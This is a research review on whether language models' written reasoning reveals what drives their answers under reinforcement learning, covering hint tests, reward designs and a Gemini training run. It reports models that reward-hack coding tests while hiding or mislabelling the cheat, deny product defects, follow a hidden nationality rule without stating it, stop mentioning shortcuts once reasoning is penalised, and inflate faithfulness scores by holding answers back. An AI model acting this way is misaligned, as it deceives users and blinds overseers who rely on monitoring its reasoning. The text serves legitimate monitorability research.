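| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Rules and panel |
|---|---|---|
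| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

The choice of judge affects how the models rank as well as their measured rates of acknowledging hints. Among the 12 models, Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh with one judge and first with the other, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth. The rates also depend on the kind of hint. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models acknowledged 79.4% of hints about stolen answer keys but only 35.5% of claims that they had given the answer before. For hints citing an expert's opinion, the rate was 53.9% with one judge and 97.3% with the other. A rate that levels off at 54% during training with one judge could therefore be close to 100% with another.

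Sampling the same question many times can help show whether a model is able to disclose a hint at all. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the professor reached almost 90% for Gemma-3-4B. Individual responses could still mention the hint rarely, since a 13% chance per response would produce at least one mention in 16 attempts 89% of the time. But even occasional mentions give training a behaviour to strengthen. For hints in metadata or marked with black squares, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention in the small instruction-tuned models, so reinforcement learning would have had few mentions to reinforce.

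### Training on arithmetic with unreliable hints

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) put hints into the training problems. They trained Gemma-3-1B on multiplication and division, adding a Stanford professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. The reward depended only on the numerical answer. Copying the guess gets an average reward of 0.75, so a small model that calculates correctly less than 75% of the time gets more reward by copying.

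With ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy levelled off at about 75%. The model increasingly followed wrong hints, while the share of responses whose reasoning contained the hinted number stayed low and unstable. This share covers all responses, including those that did not follow the hint, so it differs from the usual hint acknowledgement rate. It also counts responses in which the model calculated that number itself. Since most hints were right, correct calculations would often have produced the hinted number anyway, so the low share suggests that the model often wrote neither the hint nor a correct calculation before answering.

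Jia and colleagues then compared how sensitive the answer was to the hint in the prompt and to the hint in the reasoning. They changed the number in one place at a time by flipping its sign, doubling it or replacing it at random. For each change they measured the shift in the answer's probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The score is

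(KL_reasoning − KL_prompt) / (KL_reasoning + KL_prompt)

The score is −1 if only changing the prompt shifts the answer and +1 if only changing the reasoning does. For example, if changing the prompt shifts the answer by 0.4 nats and changing the reasoning shifts it by 0.1, the score is −0.6. Under ordinary training, the score grew more negative with all three kinds of change, so the model was relying more on the hint in the prompt. Some of this may repeat the earlier finding, because there is little to change in the reasoning when it rarely mentions the hint.

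### Four changes to the training update

Jia and colleagues tried four ways of making the model learn through its reasoning. None of them changes how the model generates responses or how the reward scores them. They change only the update that follows:

- **Update mask:** during the update, the answer tokens cannot draw on the prompt, so they have to draw on the reasoning.
- **Gradient mask:** the answer tokens can still draw on the prompt, but the update does not strengthen that connection.
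- **CoT Gradient:** only the positions in the written reasoning contribute directly to the change in the model's weights.
- **FACT (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training):** the method distorts the model's internal representation of the prompt in a harmful direction, then trains the model to cope with the distortion.

On arithmetic, all four methods made the hinted number appear much more often in the reasoning. CoT Gradient also clearly improved accuracy when the hint was wrong. The sensitivity score stayed near or above zero for the first three methods and improved less consistently for FACT.

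The team also trained larger Gemma models to repair computer programs, rewarding them for passing a set of visible tests. The models learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs, and they passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never revealed the table, and the gradient mask did not help. The other three methods made the table appear in the reasoning much more often, but the models still cheated. In one printed example, the model trained with FACT writes the table in its reasoning but describes it as a corrected version of the program, so a reader could spot the cheating only from the code.

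A third experiment is closer to normal RLVR because the training problems contained no hints. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics and added wrong hints only when testing it. Among responses that followed a hint, the share that acknowledged it fell during ordinary training. With CoT Gradient, the model followed wrong hints about as often, but its reasoning contained the hinted number in about 90% of those cases, so the fall under ordinary training was not due to a limit on the rates the test could detect. Both runs used the same reward, which suggests that a model can learn to disclose more without being rewarded for it. Jia and colleagues did not try the two masks here because they take too much computation.

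### A loan officer that never mentions nationality

*Do models say what they learn?* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment in which researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to recommend approving or rejecting loans. Under a hidden rule, an answer counted as correct if it approved a Canadian or rejected an American. After training, the model followed this rule on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications, but it never gave nationality as a reason in its reasoning. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly in a summary of the application.

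The reasoning had changed in a less obvious way. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the applicant's expenses exceeded their income by $1,090. The model described this shortfall as a minor concern when the applicant was Canadian, but as a sign of financial strain and a high risk of default when the applicant was American.

To test whether the slanted reasoning affected the recommendation, the researchers took 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality, changed the nationality in the application, kept the reasoning fixed and asked for a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. They therefore depended mostly on the written reasoning, even though it left out the nationality that had slanted it. This is a counterexample to the idea that when an answer depends on the written reasoning, the reasoning will mention the information the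 model used.

The researchers repeated the experiment with rules based on other attributes, such as age, education and income. Before training, they measured whether responses that openly used the attribute were more likely to be correct. Training tended to make open use more common when those responses were more likely to be correct and rarer when they were less likely to be. This supports the view that the reward affects disclosure only through disclosure's link with correct answers. The changes were small, and the judge had trouble deciding what counted as using an attribute. The model had also already had ordinary chat training, which may have discouraged it from citing nationality or gender.

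### Why acknowledgement and dependence can move in opposite directions

A model can acknowledge hints more often without depending more on its reasoning if it pays closer attention to the prompt. It may then report the hint in its reasoning and also follow the hint directly when it answers. Xiong and colleagues found signs of this in the models' attention, which shows roughly where a model draws information from but is only a rough guide to what causes an answer. Checkpoints whose reasoning was easier to monitor drew more on the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, and their answers tended to draw less on the reasoning.

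Jia and colleagues found a similar mismatch on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 did so in 54.3%. But when the researchers blocked the models' access to their reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answer probabilities shifted less than the R1 model's. The researchers consider this measure unreliable, partly because the models came out in the opposite order on another measure, based on how small changes to the reasoning would affect the answer. The mismatch is still possible, because the hint remained in the prompt, where the models could use it without the reasoning.

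A hint can also slant the reasoning without appearing in it, as in the loan experiment and in the distilled models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested. If training made a model's answers depend more on such reasoning, the model would still never acknowledge the hint.

Models can also admit to using hints more often as their answers come to depend more on their written reasoning. Xiong and colleagues replaced the conclusion at the end of a model's reasoning and checked whether the answer changed to match. Qwen3-4B checkpoints that did well on this test also tended to do well on the hint test for most kinds of question. For the smaller distilled model, results on the two tests matched well in mathematics, but how well they matched varied in other subjects.

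The rate at which a model acknowledges hints can also fall because it stops following most of them. After RLVR, Tulu-3-8B almost never followed wrong suggestions on arithmetic if it reasoned first. A hint test, which counts only answers that follow the hint, would therefore leave out almost all the questions on which written reasoning now protected the answer. In the few remaining cases, the model might mention the hint unusually rarely, even if it relied on its calculations more than before. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing checkpoints only on hints that all of them follow, but very few such hints may remain after successful training.

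## What happens when training rewards the dependence itself

When models are rewarded only for final answers, those answers sometimes hardly depend on the written reasoning. Reinforcement learning might cause this however it is set up, or the models might have started with reasoning too poor to be worth following. Researchers can test these explanations by changing either the reasoning the models start with or the reward, while keeping the rest of the training the same. If a small change raises dependence, then reinforcement learning does not inevitably make it low.

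### A few worked solutions first

Yu and colleagues, who found that plain RLVR does not reliably raise dependence, returned to eight puzzles on which CIR and SR had both ended near zero. The puzzles included rotating a matrix, counting the ones in a binary number and solving small sudokus. The researchers asked o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write out solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned their model on only the reasoning from 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these solutions, then trained it with the usual outcome-based reward.

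| Worked solutions | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Without worked solutions, CIR fell from about 0.1 during training and SR from about 0.2. With them, both scores rose, although the reward was the same. Final accuracy was also higher, especially with the larger sets.

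Even two examples had an effect. They are too few to teach a small model how to solve these puzzles, but they can show it that it should write out intermediate results. On one matrix puzzle, the model trained without examples described the operations it needed to perform, while the model trained with 64 examples and RLVR wrote out the matrix after each operation. The examples probably made the reasoning accurate enough that following it earned more reward than answering directly, and ordinary training then strengthened the habit of following it.

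Yu and colleagues chose these puzzles for their low scores, so a second run might have scored slightly higher by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain such a large increase or why more examples helped more. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from a stronger tendency to use it. Swapping reasoning between the versions would help separate the two.

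### Adding CIR or SR to the reward

Yu and colleagues also tried to raise dependence without expert solutions, by adding one of their two scores to the reward:

reward = correctness + β · CIR, or reward = correctness + α · SR

To save computation, they measured CIR at ten points in the reasoning instead of after every token. A weight of 1 worked best for both scores.

Each reward raised the score it targeted, as expected, and generally raised the other score too. The rise in the other score is better evidence of a real change, because CIR comes from the trained model and SR comes from a second model.

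Final accuracy was about the same as with the outcome-based reward alone. The model trained with the CIR reward learned more slowly at first and was still behind at step 30, but it ended close to the ordinary model, as did three further runs. On puzzles that the model could almost never solve, the extra rewards did not reliably help, because they contain no information about how to find the answer.

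A model can inflate its SR score by copying the question into its reasoning. Scores also rose on Yu and colleagues' stricter version of SR, which removes such restatements, so copying does not explain the whole gain.

Another weakness is that both rewards can go to wrong answers. With a weight of 1, a wrong answer with clear reasoning earns 1 from SR, the same as a right answer with vague reasoning. One puzzle asks for the smallest number of swaps that makes a string of ones and zeros alternate. In a printed response, the model trained with the CIR reward invents two lists of about twenty numbers, mostly in the hundreds, and answers 557. Nobody could have predicted 557 from the question, so the answer may depend heavily on the nonsensical text before it.

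The model trained with the SR reward does no better on the string 11111000000. It counts 10 swaps for each of the two possible patterns and concludes that the answer is −1 because the two numbers are equal. The correct answer is 3. Both rewards made concrete steps and calculations more common, but neither ensured that the calculations were right.

### Rewarding reasoning that needs its order

In *CRoS*, a separate team (Yu, Chen and colleagues) rewards a model for a high F, their score for how much less likely an answer becomes when its reasoning steps are reordered. During training, they use two reorderings of each piece of reasoning and leave out reasoning with fewer than four steps.

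The size of F varies a lot between questions, so they use it only to rank the correct responses to the same question. If k of the responses are correct, the one with rank j, counting up from the lowest F, receives

bonus = 0.3 · ( 2(j − 1)/(k − 1) − 1 )

With five correct responses, the bonuses are −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. A correct response earns 1 before the bonus, so even the lowest-ranked one keeps 0.7. Wrong responses get no bonus, and neither does a response that is the only correct one in its group. (Every response can also earn 0.2 for using the right format.)

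The bonus also lets GRPO learn from groups in which every response is correct, which it can't do with an outcome-based reward alone. Some of the benefit might therefore come from having any sensible ranking, rather than this particular one.

Yu, Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, on two kinds of puzzle. One asks about relationships between siblings, friends and colleagues, and the other, Survo, asks for the missing numbers in a grid with given row and column totals. They then tested the model on five kinds of puzzle that it had not trained on, with 100 problems of each kind. The table also gives results for rewards based on the older truncation and added-mistakes tests:

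| Added to the outcome-based reward | Accuracy on familiar puzzles | Accuracy on unseen puzzles | Hint acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 2.0% | 37.0% | 20.2% |
| Nothing | 34.5% | 41.8% | 18.8% |
| Early answering | 33.0% | 34.2% | 4.8% |
| CIR | 32.5% | 34.2% | 10.7% |
| Added mistakes | 34.5% | 43.0% | 16.1% |
| SR | 31.0% | 43.8% | 13.3% |
| CRoS | 34.5% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

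CRoS did best on the unseen puzzles, but its five-point lead over the outcome-based reward is uncertain because the test had only 500 problems. When the researchers repeated the test with 2,500 problems, the lead shrank to 1.3 points (44.9% against 43.6%). On a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, the lead was two points. So CRoS may improve accuracy a little, and it doesn't seem to harm it.

The researchers also had another model judge whether the reasoning was correct. With one attempt per problem, the CRoS model gave a right answer 45.8% of the time, and both a right answer and correct reasoning 19.4% of the time. The figures were 44.2% and 18.8% for the model trained with the outcome-based reward, and 36.0% and 15.3% for the untrained model. In all three cases, between 42% and 43% of the right answers came with correct reasoning, so CRoS did not increase that share.

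None of these measures directly tests whether the CRoS model's answers depend more on its reasoning. A direct test would change the reasoning and let the trained model answer. The training score is not such a test because it comes from the frozen original model.

### Why a CIR reward was harmless in one study and harmful in the other

Yu and colleagues found that adding CIR to the reward preserves accuracy. In the *CRoS* experiments, adding it lowered accuracy on unseen puzzles from 41.8% to 34.2%, below the untrained model's 37.0%. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Yu and colleagues tested their models on the kinds of puzzle they had trained on. On familiar puzzles, the CIR reward lowered Gemma's accuracy by only two points, which leaves the loss on unseen puzzles to explain.

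That loss also depends on the training puzzles. Yu, Chen and colleagues trained other copies of Gemma on Survo alone and on five kinds of game, then tested them on unseen puzzles:

| Training puzzles | Outcome-based reward alone | With CIR | With CRoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships and Survo | 41.8% | 34.2% | 46.8% |
| Survo alone | 39.2% | 43.4% | 45.0% |
| Five kinds of game | 40.8% | 39.2% | 41.0% |

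The CIR reward helped with Survo alone and made little difference with five games. The large loss appeared in only one of the three settings, so these results do not show that rewarding CIR generally harms transfer.

Accuracy also depends on how the score enters the reward. For the main comparison, the researchers added the raw CIR score with a weight of 1, but they ranked the CRoS scores and gave them a weight of 0.3. When they treated CIR the same way as CRoS, accuracy on unseen puzzles rose from 34.2% to 39.4%, which recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy. CRoS also needed the ranking and lower weight, since its accuracy with raw scores and a weight of 1 was 41.2%, slightly below that of the outcome-based reward alone.

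The starting models are probably another reason. Qwen2.5-3B had at most 1,024 tokens for its reasoning, and on many of Yu and colleagues' puzzles it ended up writing a sentence or two with no calculations. Almost any training that pushed the answer to depend on the text could improve on that. Gemma had much more useful reasoning to lose. It had up to 4,096 tokens, and it wrote 1,890 on average after ordinary training but only 316 with the CIR reward.

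### How a model can raise the score without reasoning better

A model can raise its CIR by keeping the answer unlikely until the end. Suppose two pieces of reasoning start from the same point and both finish with the answer at 0.95:

| Share of the reasoning read | Steady progress | Answer held back |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
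| CIR | about 0.12 | about 0.22 |

Each step in the middle column narrows down the answer, as a reader would want. The early steps in the right-hand column contribute nothing visible, yet that column's score is almost twice as high. Deleting any checks after the answer also raises CIR.

The trained Gemma models behaved roughly as this predicts. With the CIR reward, 31% of steps contained useful information, compared with 52% after ordinary training, and 30% of responses explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74% for CRoS. Adding SR to the CIR reward lengthened the reasoning again, from 316 tokens to 1,376, but accuracy on unseen puzzles recovered only to 38.2%.

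Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that models write less so that the answer becomes more of a guess and changes whenever someone cuts the text. This explanation is plausible for the early-answering reward, which counts changed answers. It fits CIR less well, because a model that is equally unsure throughout has a CIR near zero. A more likely explanation for CIR is that models hold the answer back or delete checks.

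Rewarding a model when a planted mistake changes its answer creates a different problem, because the model loses reward if it notices and repairs the mistake. After such training, 12% of responses contained words such as "wait" or "actually", compared with 18% after ordinary training. On Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, 31% of steps tried out a calculation, compared with 80%. Accuracy on unseen puzzles did not fall, but the reward was not meant to make the model check its work less.

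The argument for CRoS is that reordering steps doesn't change their content. To support it, Yu, Chen and colleagues inserted, at different points in otherwise unchanged reasoning, a sentence that revealed the answer. Depending on the position, the early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, the added-mistakes score from 0.36 to 0.54, and the CRoS score only from 0.07 to 0.12. But the scores use different scales, and the highest CRoS score was about 70% above the lowest, compared with 50% for the added-mistakes score. A truncation score such as early answering should also change with position, since a model that reads the answer in the first line no longer needs the other lines.

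CRoS could also have loopholes. A model could list several possible answers and put the right one last, so that reordering would often leave a wrong one at the end. The frozen model would then be less likely to choose the right answer, and F would rise even though the reasoning was no better. The reported experiments show no sign that Gemma learned to do this, and its reasoning was nearly as long as after ordinary training.

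### More open about hints and more easily misled

CRoS raised hint acknowledgement to 34.0%, while none of the other rewards improved on the untrained model's 20.2%. The judge sometimes accepted vague phrases such as "the provided information", so the researchers also counted only responses that named the source of the hint. CRoS still led by that count, with 26.0% compared with 13.3% for the outcome-based reward alone.

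One example asks for the chance of exactly two heads in six coin tosses, which is 0.234375, but the question comes with metadata giving 0.24609375. The model trained with the added-mistakes reward writes the right multiplication but gives the metadata's number as its result, and never mentions the metadata. The CRoS model calculates the right number and writes that the metadata gives a different one, which makes its reasoning much easier to monitor, but it still gives the metadata's wrong answer.

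The CRoS model also followed hints more often, at a rate of 21.8%, compared with 13.9% after ordinary training and 10.6% before training. Multiplying these rates by the share of cases in which the model did not acknowledge the hint gives a rough estimate of how often it followed a hint silently, which is about 14% for CRoS, 11% after ordinary training and 8% before training. Silent hint-following therefore probably became more common, even though the model acknowledged a larger share of the hints it followed.

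The CRoS model also declined to answer less often on one set of unanswerable questions, 64.9% of the time compared with 68.7% after ordinary training. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its written reasoning is more likely to carry a bad idea from that reasoning into its answer. The dependence itself could cause this problem, so a better reward might not remove it.

Some evidence from other models is consistent with this. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They report that models with higher dependence scores were more easily swayed by a user's opinion. The models came from different companies and differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that dependence was the cause.

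### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use no reward for correct answers at all. They take a model that has already finished its main training and reward it for reasoning that makes its output easier to predict. The quantity they try to raise is conditional mutual information, which measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the question. For the i-th of n responses to the same question, the reward is

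reward = (1/|sᵢ|) · [ log π(sᵢ | x, cᵢ) − log( (1/n) Σₖ π(sᵢ | x, cₖ) ) ]

Here x is the question, cᵢ and sᵢ are the reasoning and output of response i, |sᵢ| is the number of tokens in the output, and the sum runs over the reasoning of all n responses. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning from each of three other responses. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the probability is 0.9 after all four pieces of reasoning, the reward is zero.

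This is in effect a swap test during training, with replacement text taken from the model's other attempts at the same question. It therefore misses some dependence. If all four attempts work out 17 × 24 correctly, swapping in text from any of them will still lead to 408, so the reward is zero even if the answer depends on every line.

Anwar and colleagues add two safeguards. They count the highest rewards in each group equally, so training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. They also limit how far the output after a given piece of reasoning can move from what the original model would have produced. Without this limit, a model could develop a private code, such as beginning with "First" when it is going to cheat and "To start" when it is not. The mutual-information reward changes only the reasoning tokens, much like one of the changes to the training update in *Faithfulness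 as Information Flow*.

They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter coding model that had learned to pass visible tests by cheating and to hide this from a monitor reading its reasoning. Hidden tests showed which programs really worked:

| Model | Cheated | Really solved the problem | Cheating caught by the monitor | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
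| Rewarded for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Mutual information with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Mutual information without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

The model cheated much less, although the reward did not target cheating, and the monitor caught more of the cheating that remained. Longer reasoning alone does not explain this, since rewarding length produced reasoning of nearly the same length but few of the gains. To see what had changed, the researchers had one version of the model write code from another version's reasoning. Most of the improvement came from the new reasoning. The old model could already write correct code when given reasoning that led to it, but it rarely wrote such reasoning itself.

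The method also worked on a customer-service model that had learned to deny product defects. Explicit denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the share of the remaining deception that a monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. In a third experiment, earlier training had shortened a model's reasoning and made it less complete. The method restored 56.3% of the lost quality on science questions, but only 23.6% on competition mathematics. The reasoning stayed much shorter than the original.

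The evidence that answers came to depend more on the reasoning is weaker. Cutting the reasoning short had a larger effect after training in the coding and customer-service experiments, but not in a separate experiment with harmful requests. In that experiment, a monitor still became better at predicting whether the model would give an unsafe answer. On one set of requests, its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. So reasoning can become more informative to a reader without having more influence on the answer.

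Anwar and colleagues also looked for stretches of reasoning that changed the probability of the final answer by at least 10 percentage points. For the model with shortened reasoning, the share of responses containing such a stretch rose from 37.4% to 41.9% on science questions, an increase that could easily be due to chance. On a set of ethical questions with a misleading cue, the share rose from 24% to 32%, but the reasoning had become more than twice as long and such stretches made up a smaller part of it.

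### A penalty that reached the reasoning by accident

The mutual-information reward does not specify which words a model should use or avoid, but Google accidentally used a penalty that came closer to doing so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts, or by still taking them but no longer writing about them.

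Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. The drop in suspicious words would therefore have been very misleading to a monitor.

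The run was small and not part of any production model, and it measured what the model disclosed in its reasoning, not whether its answers depended on that reasoning. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty is therefore a much more likely cause of the model's failure to mention shortcuts in the first run than reinforcement learning in general.
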